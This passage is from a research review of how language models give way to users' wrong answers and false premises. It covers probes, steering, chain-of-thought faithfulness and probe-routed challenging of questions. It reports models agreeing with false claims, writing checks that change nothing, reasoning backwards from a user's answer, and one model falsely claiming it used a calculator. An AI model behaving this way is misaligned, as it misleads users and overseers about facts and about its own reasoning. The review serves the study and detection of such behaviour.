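The attention heads were much less distinct. The researchers disabled 96 heads across six layers and found 26 that mattered more for the warm persona than for flattery or avoiding conflict. They found none specific to either of those two. According to the paper's abstract, the three modes use distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads.

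Adding the flattery directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change the persona caused, but removing each persona's directions from its own run had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the layer. So the directions can produce the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on them. This supports decodability and a limited form of use, and mostly counts against separation.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched individual attention heads in three models of up to eight billion parameters and found that the heads important for sycophancy tended to be important for lying too, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.93. Some of this overlap could come from heads that matter for any factual answer. Still, it suggests that models could use many of the same heads for both, even though truth probes trained on other falsehoods fail on sycophantic answers.

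The signals for different kinds of sycophancy are also more distinct in some models than in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes on conversations where a model abandoned a factual correction and tested them on conversations where it abandoned a neutral stance on a matter of opinion. The probes had an AUROC of 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A monitor might therefore need different training data for each model.

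### When the claim is only implied

Most of these experiments ask the model the very question that the user's claim answers, so, like the logic prompts, they can't show whether a model would check the claim spontaneously. (A model that reasons in writing first could also give way partway through its reasoning.)

Vennemeyer and colleagues came closest to testing this with SYCON-Bench, in which users press false presuppositions over several turns without stating them outright. They derived new directions from labelled replies to the test and used them to steer the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the presupposition 0.26 turns earlier on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. Changing an internal signal can therefore affect how long a model keeps objecting when nobody has asked it to judge the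 presupposition. But the effect is small, and steering a model towards agreement can stop it objecting without showing what produced the objection.

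## Written double-checking: when the words of verification do no work

Most of those experiments tested answers that a model gives straight away. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and it often contains sentences such as "Wait, let me check that." Such a sentence marks a real check only if what follows can change the answer, even though it looks like the spontaneous checks that are hard to find in hidden states. In the CountDown game, the written verdicts did depend on a comparison with the target, but the format was rigid and the training rewarded reaching the target.

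Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give an extreme example from ordinary reasoning, in which a Qwen model had to count the ways nine baseball players could choose among three ice cream flavours. It reached the correct answer, then checked its work 13 times without changing the answer. This doesn't prove that the checks were empty, because a real check would also leave a correct answer unchanged. To find out whether a check could have changed the answer, researchers have to insert a mistake for it to catch.

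### Changing a step to see whether it matters

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with 11 models, ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. They treated each sentence of the reasoning as a step and changed its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. Then they cut the reasoning off after that step, added "The final result is", and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

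Suppose a model works out that 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 + 20 = 200, then writes a check: "12 × 15 is 180, and adding 20 gives 200." The researchers alter the check, the steps before it, or both. With made-up numbers, the probability that the model answers 200 might be:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

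The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two differences:

TTS = ½(|0.98 − 0.96| + |0.70 − 0.10|) = 0.31

The first row measures whether the answer needs the check when the earlier steps are correct. It usually doesn't, because 200 is already in the text. The second row tests the check better, because the earlier steps contain errors and the check has the right numbers. If the model ignored the check and answered from the altered steps, both probabilities in that row might be 0.10, and the score would be close to zero.

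Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it hardly affects the answer. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Very few steps had a large effect. When a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worked on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3.

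Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute this more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005. The researchers sorted only the low-scoring steps by type, so their results don't show what share of all checks are decorative.

Deleting steps gives similar results. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on shortened reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly what was left.)

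A low score can have other causes, though. If a problem is easy enough for the model to solve without writing anything, changing the text won't change the answer, and even a good check will score near zero. A model might also detect that an altered number is wrong and ignore it, which would be a form of checking. And because the researchers ask for the answer right after the step, the score misses any effect the step would have had on the text that followed. For example, "Did I miss a case?" contains no result, but it may lead to a calculation that changes the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and say it may not capture every causal path.

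### Steering a model to use its own check

If a model ignores a correct check, the information it needs is in the text but doesn't affect the answer. The small models in *The Validation Gap* also failed to use a correct sum in their own late layers, and moving the sum to an early layer helped. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with written steps.

They subtracted the average hidden state at the end of steps that scored zero from the average for steps that scored at least 0.9, then added the resulting direction to every token of a chosen step. In one test, the step contained a planted error that the model had ignored. Adding the direction made a Qwen model follow the error and get the answer wrong in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random direction. For a Llama model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. On average, it also increased attention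 to the step by 193%.

The reverse test was less convincing. In cases where the model had followed a planted error, the researchers subtracted the direction to make it disregard the step. This corrected 54.2% of a Llama model's wrong answers on MATH, but a random direction corrected 47.9%. Every case began with a wrong answer, so no disturbance could lower the score.

The experiment on checks has the same design. The researchers selected cases where the earlier steps contained errors, the written check was correct but decorative, and the model gave the wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases, which suggests that models can use many of the checks they normally ignore. But in the reverse test, adding random directions corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems. The 51% is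 therefore hard to interpret without testing random directions here too.

### Answers that can be read before the reasoning ends

Another way to look for empty reasoning is to find out when the answer first becomes readable. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They cut off the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

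- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learned which ones to weight most. (Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance.)
- The model itself had to choose an answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, if any.

On MMLU, a broad test that depends mainly on recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

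On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference fell from 0.417 on MMLU to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. It fell less for GPT-OSS, from 0.435 to 0.227, so that model's reasoning on hard questions may still have been partly performative. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) similarly conclude in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

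A model can still change an answer that a probe can read early. Someone who is 90% sure that Einstein's prize was for 1921 can still look it up and be prepared to change their mind. On a question about the output of some Python code, the probe had reached about 90% for one option when DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe then moved to a different answer. Early confidence makes a later check less likely to change the answer, but only an intervention can show that the check couldn't have changed it.

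### Backtracking and belief

Boppana and colleagues also examined backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They write in their abstract that these occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the difference in their counts is less striking. Among DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, such moments were less than half as common in the 215 where the probe's confidence never fell below 90% (0.020 per step) as in the 307 where it did (0.045 per step).

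The timing was inconsistent too. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written change of mind tended to come before the jump. Changing the length of the window or the size of the jump altered these results substantially.

So backtracking is evidence of real uncertainty, but fairly weak evidence, and most checks could still have no effect on the answer. Suppose a model writes 20 checks on easy questions and 45 in the same amount of text on harder ones, and that none of the first group and 15 of the second affect the answer. Checks are then more than twice as common where the model is unsure, yet 50 of the 65 don't affect the answer. *Reasoning Theater* compares how often checks appear in different responses, while the True-Thinking Score measures an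 individual step's effect on the answer.

Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. When a model can answer without reasoning, probes can read the answer early and the written steps contribute little. On harder questions, the model has to work out the answer in writing, so mistakes in that work, and checks that find them, can change the result. In the DeepSeek family, MMLU is harder for the smaller models, and their text stayed closer to what the probes could read than the larger models' text did.

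It is therefore hard to tell from the text alone whether a model is checking a false premise in an easy question. The model can start explaining what Einstein did to earn the 1920 prize without reasoning, and by the time it writes about double-checking the details, its answer may no longer depend on the text.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

A check can also fail because the model bases it on the answer it is supposed to test. In 2025, Anthropic published an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models at the time. The user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the user also asked the model to double-check this. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the user was right. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer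 is 3.

The researchers traced the 0.8 with an attribution graph, which maps how features (interpretable patterns in the model's internal activity) contribute to later features and finally to the next token. The graph led back from the 0.8 to the user's suggested answer of 4 and to the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. A check like this can't fail, because the same method would have turned a suggested answer of 3 into a cosine of 0.6 and confirmed 3 instead. When the user gave no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

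In this example, the model's written reasoning looked like a check but continued from the user's premise. However, the graph describes a substitute model that the researchers trained to imitate the original with more interpretable parts, and it captures only a fraction of the original's computation. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to the user's 4. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this one example shows that models can reason backwards from a suggestion, but not how often they do.

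### The sentence where the model gives way

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied this on a larger scale by looking for the sentences at which a reasoning model turns towards a user's wrong answer. The study tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions that each model usually got right without pressure. Each question followed several turns of conversation designed to create emotional pressure. In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The model favoured the correct answer by about 220 to 1 until its fifth sentence, which cited the destroyed village. After that sentence, it favoured the user's answer by about 11 to 1.

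Duszenko measured a sentence's importance by having the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = accuracy before the sentence − accuracy after it

If 14 of the 20 continuations that start before the sentence are correct, and 3 of the 20 that start after it are correct, the sentence's importance is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance was at least 0.5, and a correct anchor if it raised accuracy by at least 0.5. Unlike the True-Thinking Score, this method lets the model keep writing, so it includes the sentence's effect on later reasoning.

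Probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence distinguished sycophantic from correct anchors with a balanced accuracy of 74–85%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each group, so guessing gives 50%. A monitor would face a harder task, because most sentences are neither kind of anchor. The probes reached 73–78% against neutral sentences.

The text alone was sometimes just as informative. In another test with a lower threshold for anchors, Duszenko compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words in each sentence:

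| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Only the Llama model had a clear internal signal beyond the wording. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines a transformer with a different kind of network, may carry the signal in parts he didn't probe. He also proposes that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress the correct answer, but he didn't test either idea with an intervention.

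"Anchor" may also be too strong a word. There were 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, but only 101 of those responses ended in sycophancy. Accuracy can't repeatedly fall by 50 points without recovering in between, so many of these sentences can't have permanently committed the model to a sycophantic answer.

### Decided in advance or along the way?

Duszenko's probes were only 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. He concludes that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. But 68% is above chance, and a simple probe could miss a decision the model had already made.

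Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, provide evidence against his conclusion. They gave three models of four to eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggested answer. They labelled a response as motivated if the hint had changed the answer to the hinted option, and excluded responses that mentioned the hint. Non-linear probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text, and probes applied at the end did better. However, GPT-5-nano is a small model, and the probes were trained on thousands of labelled questions.

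The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the prompt could make a change of answer likely while the written reasoning determines whether it happens. Models follow hints more readily when they are unsure, so a probe could use a model's initial uncertainty to predict whether it will change its answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. The probes could do this at the start of the reasoning, were near chance in the middle, and improved again towards the end. In the Qwen and Gemma models, accuracy at the end was above 86% in every setting, and it was high even when the model hadn't followed the hint. So the model can represent the user's answer just before giving a different one.

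### Reasoning reduces sycophancy and can hide it

None of this means that written reasoning is useless against pressure. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared six mostly older models with and without reasoning. They asked each question neutrally, then added a wrong answer from either the user or "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often the models switched to that answer after getting the neutral version right:

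| Model | User, no reasoning | User, reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

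Reasoning helped five of the six models, often a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way more often with it.

Feng and colleagues also tracked how strongly the hidden states of the three open models favoured the neutral answer over the suggested one as the reasoning progressed. The balance moved towards the neutral answer when reasoning led a model out of sycophancy, and towards the suggested answer when reasoning led it into sycophancy. They take this as evidence that the outcome isn't fixed at the start. But they had sorted the responses by the model's answers with and without reasoning, so some movement between the two was almost bound to appear.

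The text's omissions are a better reason to doubt it. In most of the rescued responses, the reasoning contained no mention of the suggestion and no closer examination of the suggested option than usual. So a model can avoid following a false suggestion without writing anything that looks like a check. Pressure also left the length, vocabulary, grammar and tone of the reasoning almost unchanged.

When the models did give way on questions with a correct answer, their reasoning most often supported a different option or none, and the conclusion then switched to the user's. A reader could catch that inconsistency, but invented facts and faulty calculations, which were less frequent, were harder to spot. On matters of opinion, the models tended to argue only for the suggested side. Feng and colleagues call this reasoning deceptive, but models also make factual and arithmetical mistakes when nobody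 has suggested an answer. To show that the pressure caused these errors, the researchers would have to compare them with the errors in wrong answers given without a suggestion.

Written reasoning may leave out a hint that influenced the answer and still describe other influences correctly, so the omission doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint-based tests overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is, and that better tools can show it to be reliable in some cases.

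### Copied from the professor or worked out?

Ivanova and colleagues turned this problem into a benchmark. In one of its nine tasks, Qwen3-32B has answered a question with the added sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The task is to decide from its response whether it followed the hint or reached the answer independently. The researchers ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it to find the questions where the hint made a difference. In an earlier version, the professor was sometimes wrong, and language models reading the reasoning scored an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct, so the researchers made the hint point to the correct answer whenever a question had one.

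The score multiplies the share of hint-following responses that a method catches by the share of independent ones that it leaves alone. A method that gets 80% of the first and 70% of the second scores 0.56, and guessing gives 0.25. Training and the first test used mainly moral dilemmas. The second test used practical questions, such as how to remove permanent marker from wood, to find out whether the methods worked on a new subject:

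| Method | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the text, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probe on all the tokens | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The word-count classifier gives more weight to words that are rare in other responses. On the familiar subject, two other probes scored 0.66 and 0.63, and GPT-5.2 still scored 0.77 when shown a few examples. GPT-5.2 clearly did best there, so hidden states offered no advantage. On the new subject, the probe that used all the tokens did best, while the other two lost some accuracy.

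However, the new subject had only 20 questions, and the probe scored higher there than on the subject it was trained on, which suggests that luck played a part. In a companion task, the user stated a preference about a moral dilemma and the methods had to detect sycophancy. A simple probe scored 0.81 on the familiar subject, but when the subject changed to sarcasm, both the probes and the language models fell to about chance level. Much of this drop came from cutoffs that did not fit the new subject, the same fault that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every logic question.

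A method could also succeed on these labels merely by recognising questions that the model found difficult. The hint-following responses came from questions where the hint often changed the answer, and the independent ones from questions where it rarely did. In the sycophancy task, a measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.83 on its own, which was competitive with the best methods.

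Even a perfect score on the professor task would not identify uncritical acceptance. A model unsure of an answer has good reason to follow a professor, and the professor was always right on the factual questions.

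## Real questions with false assumptions, and a probe that decides when to object

A probe that detects false premises is of little use unless something acts on its output. In the most direct test so far of acting on a probe, Wagner used one to decide when a model should look for false assumptions in real users' questions. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. Wagner prompted the model only for a short answer, not for a verdict as in the logic prompts.

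### Wrong answers and questions with no answer

Wagner first studied SelfAware, a collection that mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no settled answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. He asked each of five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 300 of these questions. This gave three classes: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. The models got only 28–42% of the answerable questions right.

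He then trained two simple classifiers for each model. One used the model's confidence in its answer, measured from the probabilities of the words it wrote. The other was a probe on the hidden state. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models:

| Signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
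| Probe on the hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

A model's confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is right, but little indication of whether the question has an answer. In the smallest model, confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, on a scale where the overall average is about zero. A confidence cutoff that blocked the unanswerable questions would therefore also block most of the answerable ones the model gets wrong.

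The answerability probe, by contrast, grouped wrong answers with right ones and kept both apart from unanswerable questions. The training labels could have caused this, because they put right and wrong answers in the same class, so Wagner retrained the probe without wrong answers. It still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

But the scores near 1 are less impressive than they look. A classifier that only counts the words in each question reached 0.87 without a language model. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so they differ in vocabulary and style. A probe can therefore do well by recognising what a philosophical question looks like.

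*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models and found the same problem. Its word-based classifier scored 0.94 on SelfAware. The researchers then removed the part of each hidden state that word counts could predict, and probes on the remainder still scored 0.81 to 0.92. So the hidden states contain information beyond vocabulary, but less than the original scores suggest.

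Wagner also ran a better-controlled test that kept the wording the same and changed only the country. The models were reliable on some countries but not on others, such as Nauru. Internal signals identified the unfamiliar countries with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, while output confidence stayed between 0.42 and 0.55. Wording can't explain this result, though each test had only 28 to 59 groups of items, each pairing a familiar country with an unfamiliar one. The test shows that internal signals track whether a country is familiar to the model, but not that they track whether a premise is false.

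### Questions from Reddit

CREPE is a harder and more relevant test. Yu and colleagues collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Questions with false presuppositions and sound questions both come from this forum, so vocabulary is less useful for telling them apart. The false presuppositions are also often hard to spot. One user asks how power plants store current, though they don't store it. Another asks how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, which wrongly presupposes that the blocks are strong.

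Wagner used 500 questions of each kind. These are the AUROCs for telling them apart:

| Signal | AUROC across five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.74–0.78 |

In four of the five models, asking about the premise worked better than using confidence, but it always did worse than a probe trained on CREPE. The difference-of-means direction (the average hidden state for one class minus that for the other) beat the trained probe, probably because the probe had to fit thousands of weights to a few hundred questions.

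The drop in AUROC from about 0.98 on SelfAware to between 0.7 and 0.8 suggests that much of the earlier score came from how that collection was built. The remaining signal is moderate, and word counts may understate how much of it is available from the text. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the questions alone. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 66.9 out of 100, surprisingly close to the 70.9 scored by people who could search the web. However, these scores aren't comparable with AUROCs, and RoBERTa encodes some facts as well as information about words.

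The human score also shows how debatable the labels are. Annotators labelled a presupposition false if the most upvoted Reddit comment had identified it as false. People who saw that comment scored 85.1. In 43% of the errors people made without it, the question was ambiguous or they disagreed about whether the false presupposition mattered enough to correct. For example, one user asks how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies, which may or may not presuppose that boards run the companies day to day. We should not expect any probe to score close to 1 on such labels.

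### Telling the model to look for errors

To test whether a moderate signal is still useful, Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, none of which he had used to train the probe. He fixed the hypotheses and design in advance. The standard prompt asked for an answer. The challenge prompt added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In the probe-routed version, the model got the challenge prompt only when the probe's score suggested a false premise, with the cutoff set so that this happened for 35% of questions. As a control, he used the challenge prompt on a random 35%. He then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

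| When the model got the challenge prompt | Llama: false premises disputed | Llama: sound questions disputed | Qwen: false premises disputed | Qwen: sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe flagged the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction alone made the models much more likely to object, but did little to help them object to the right questions. Llama disputed more than half of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen disputed slightly more sound questions than questions with false premises.

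Yet when Wagner asked Qwen for a yes-or-no answer on whether each question had a false premise, it classified almost all of them as sound. The average probability it assigned to a question being sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises. The model therefore accepted nearly every question under this wording but disputed three-quarters of them under another. This resembles the misplaced cutoff that made Qwen3-0.6B always answer YES.

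Routing with the probe improved the selection of questions to dispute. With the probe, Llama disputed 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. With random routing, it would have disputed only about 18% of false premises at the same 14% rate for sound questions. This is good evidence that the signal is useful, but it doesn't show that Llama was already using it, because Wagner's software made the output depend on the information about the premise in Llama's hidden state.

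The zeros in the first row probably understate how often the models object to false premises. The standard prompt asked for an answer in a few words, the replies stopped after 24 tokens, and the detector counted only explicit denials. When Wang and colleagues let the similar Llama 3 8B answer CREPE questions normally, it corrected 19% of the false premises.

An objection is useful only if the correction is right. Wagner used a language model to compare the replies to the challenge prompt with the corrections written by CREPE's annotators. For questions with false premises, the comparison found a matching correction in 47% of Llama's replies and 61% of Qwen's. Of Llama's explicit objections to false premises, 53% had a correction that matched. Some of the others confidently gave a wrong correction, while some were right but worded too differently to be counted as a match.

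These figures also help identify uncritical acceptance. The Reddit labels don't show whether a model knew enough to reject a premise. But if Llama can write the right correction when told to look for an error, it probably knew enough, so its failure to object under the standard prompt counts as uncritical acceptance. The figures suggest this is true for about half of the false premises. For the rest, the model may not have known enough to object.

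### Out of 1,000 questions

Wagner writes that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision". Precision usually means the share of objections that are justified, and by that measure the improvement was smaller. With equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions, precision is 74 / (74 + 57), or 56%, when the model always gets the challenge prompt, and 42 / (42 + 14), or 75%, when the probe decides whether to use it. The model disputed false premises three times as often as sound questions when the probe decided, but it already disputed them 1.3 times as often when it always got the challenge prompt.

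Most real questions don't have false premises, which lowers precision in both cases. Let r be the share of questions with a false premise, t the share of false premises that the model disputes, and f the share of sound questions that it disputes. Then

precision = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Wang and colleagues estimated r by labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 13% had a false premise. If Llama behaved as it did in Wagner's test, 1,000 such questions would give:

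| | Always challenge | Challenge when the probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| False premises disputed (of 130) | 96 | 55 |
| False premises missed | 34 | 75 |
| Sound questions disputed (of 870) | 496 | 122 |
| Objections that are justified | 16% | 31% |

The probe removes about 370 mistaken objections but misses 41 more false premises. More than two-thirds of the remaining 176 objections are still mistaken. If 53% of the justified ones contain the right correction, as in Wagner's test without the probe, only about 29 of the 176 would correct a real error. For at least half of its objections to be justified while it still catches 42% of false premises, the system could dispute at most about 6% of sound questions.

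These numbers are rough. A count of 13 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%, which would put the probe's precision between 18% and 44%. At CREPE's rate of 25%, precision would be 50%. The WildChat annotators agreed on 85% of the labels. They discarded questions they couldn't judge without expertise, and false premises may be more common in those. Wagner's estimate of 14% for sound questions comes from only 120 cases. Its plausible range is 9% to 22%, over which precision at the 13% rate would fall from 41% to 22%. Rates measured on Reddit questions may also not carry over to chat conversations.

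### Catching more by disputing more

The trade-off extends beyond Wagner's prompt. Wang and colleagues, who retested the false-premise heads, also compared ways of prompting and training models to catch false premises. In almost every setting, methods that helped models catch more false premises also led them to dispute more sound questions.

The table shows some of their results on CREPE. "Corrected" means the answer clearly identified the false premise and mostly or fully explained the error (a grade of 4 or 5). "Disputed" means the answer challenged a sound question (a grade of 1 or 2).

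| Model and method | False premises corrected | Sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain answer | 71% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 82% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked first whether there is a false premise | 83% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain answer | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked first | 23% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked first, with four retrieved passages | 45% | 89% |
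| Llama 3 8B, plain answer | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked first | 41% | 93% |

Qwen's decision about when to object was unstable. Asking it first made almost no difference, but adding a few retrieved passages made it dispute nearly every sound question. The passages seem mainly to have made it more likely to object, when they should have helped it check the premises.

To compare the methods in realistic use, Wang and colleagues averaged the grades, weighting questions with false premises at 0.13 and sound questions at 0.87. Plain answering scored highest. For Gemini on CREPE, the tuned prompt would correct about 14 more false premises per 1,000 questions than plain answering, but it would also object to about 96 more sound questions. Whether the extra corrections justify the extra objections depends on how much harm each error does. The average counts a point lost on either kind of question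 equally, but missing a falsehood about cancer treatment could be much worse than objecting unnecessarily.

Many of these methods extract the premises from a question and then check each one. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the checking step by giving models premises that people had already written out. On Cancer-Myth, Llama 3 8B recognised 97% of the false premises as false, but only 22% of the true ones as true. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 93% and 33%. Gemini did better on Syn-QA², at 92% and 74%, but web search raised its accuracy on true premises only to 76%.

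The fact-checkers appear to reject premises they can't confirm. A model that does this will catch nearly every false premise, even if it isn't good at telling false from true. The paper reports only the fact-checkers' verdicts, so it doesn't show whether their output margins rank the premises well and only need a new cutoff.

Gemini's plain answers suggest that a more capable model needs a probe much less on questions like CREPE's. They corrected 71% of the false premises and disputed almost no sound questions, far better than Llama with Wagner's probe. But Gemini 3 Flash graded its own answers, and it may have been trained on the Reddit questions and comments, which date from 2019 or earlier. On Cancer-Myth, its plain answers corrected only 29% of the false premises.

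### An error limit and the questions it leaves unanswered

A system could decline to answer suspicious questions instead of disputing them. Wagner tested how many sound questions such a system could still answer if it had to guarantee answering at most 15% of those with false premises. He used separate sets of CREPE questions to train the probe, choose a cutoff, certify the error rate and test the result.

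To be certified, a cutoff must have an upper limit on its true error rate below 15%, at 95% confidence, because a small sample can have a low error rate by luck. For Qwen2.5-7B, 5 of the 77 false-premise questions in the certification set got through (6.5%). The upper limit was 13.2%, so the cutoff passed. For Qwen2.5-14B, 8 of 77 got through (10.4%) and the upper limit was 18.0%, so the cutoff failed. The other three models passed.

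Under this guarantee, the four certified models answered only 9% to 25% of the sound test questions. Llama answered the most, at 25%, along with 7.7% of the questions with false premises. Given 1,000 questions, 13% of them with false premises, it would answer about 218 sound ones and 10 with false premises. The share of answers that rest on a false premise would fall from 13% to about 4%, but Llama would decline roughly 650 sound questions.

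Certification also depended on how the questions were divided. When Wagner repeated the procedure 100 times for each of four models, the cutoff passed in only 45 to 55 of each model's runs. When it did pass, the error rate on the test questions rarely exceeded the limit, at most 4% of the time. A pass is therefore reasonably reliable, but the signal is too weak to support a useful guarantee.

### Steering a model towards "unanswerable"

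Wagner didn't change any hidden states, so his work can't show whether models use the signal themselves. The closest evidence comes from questions that are unanswerable for another reason. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" in those cases.

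They computed difference-of-means directions at many layers and token positions, then kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when they added it. With strong steering, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. With strong steering in the opposite direction, they abstained on 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones.

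Pushing a model along the direction changes whether it abstains but, like the challenge prompt, doesn't help it tell the two kinds of question apart. The selection method may also favour a direction that produces the word "unanswerable" over one that detects a missing answer. The direction classified the questions better than the models' own replies did, though a misplaced cutoff in those replies could explain some of that advantage.

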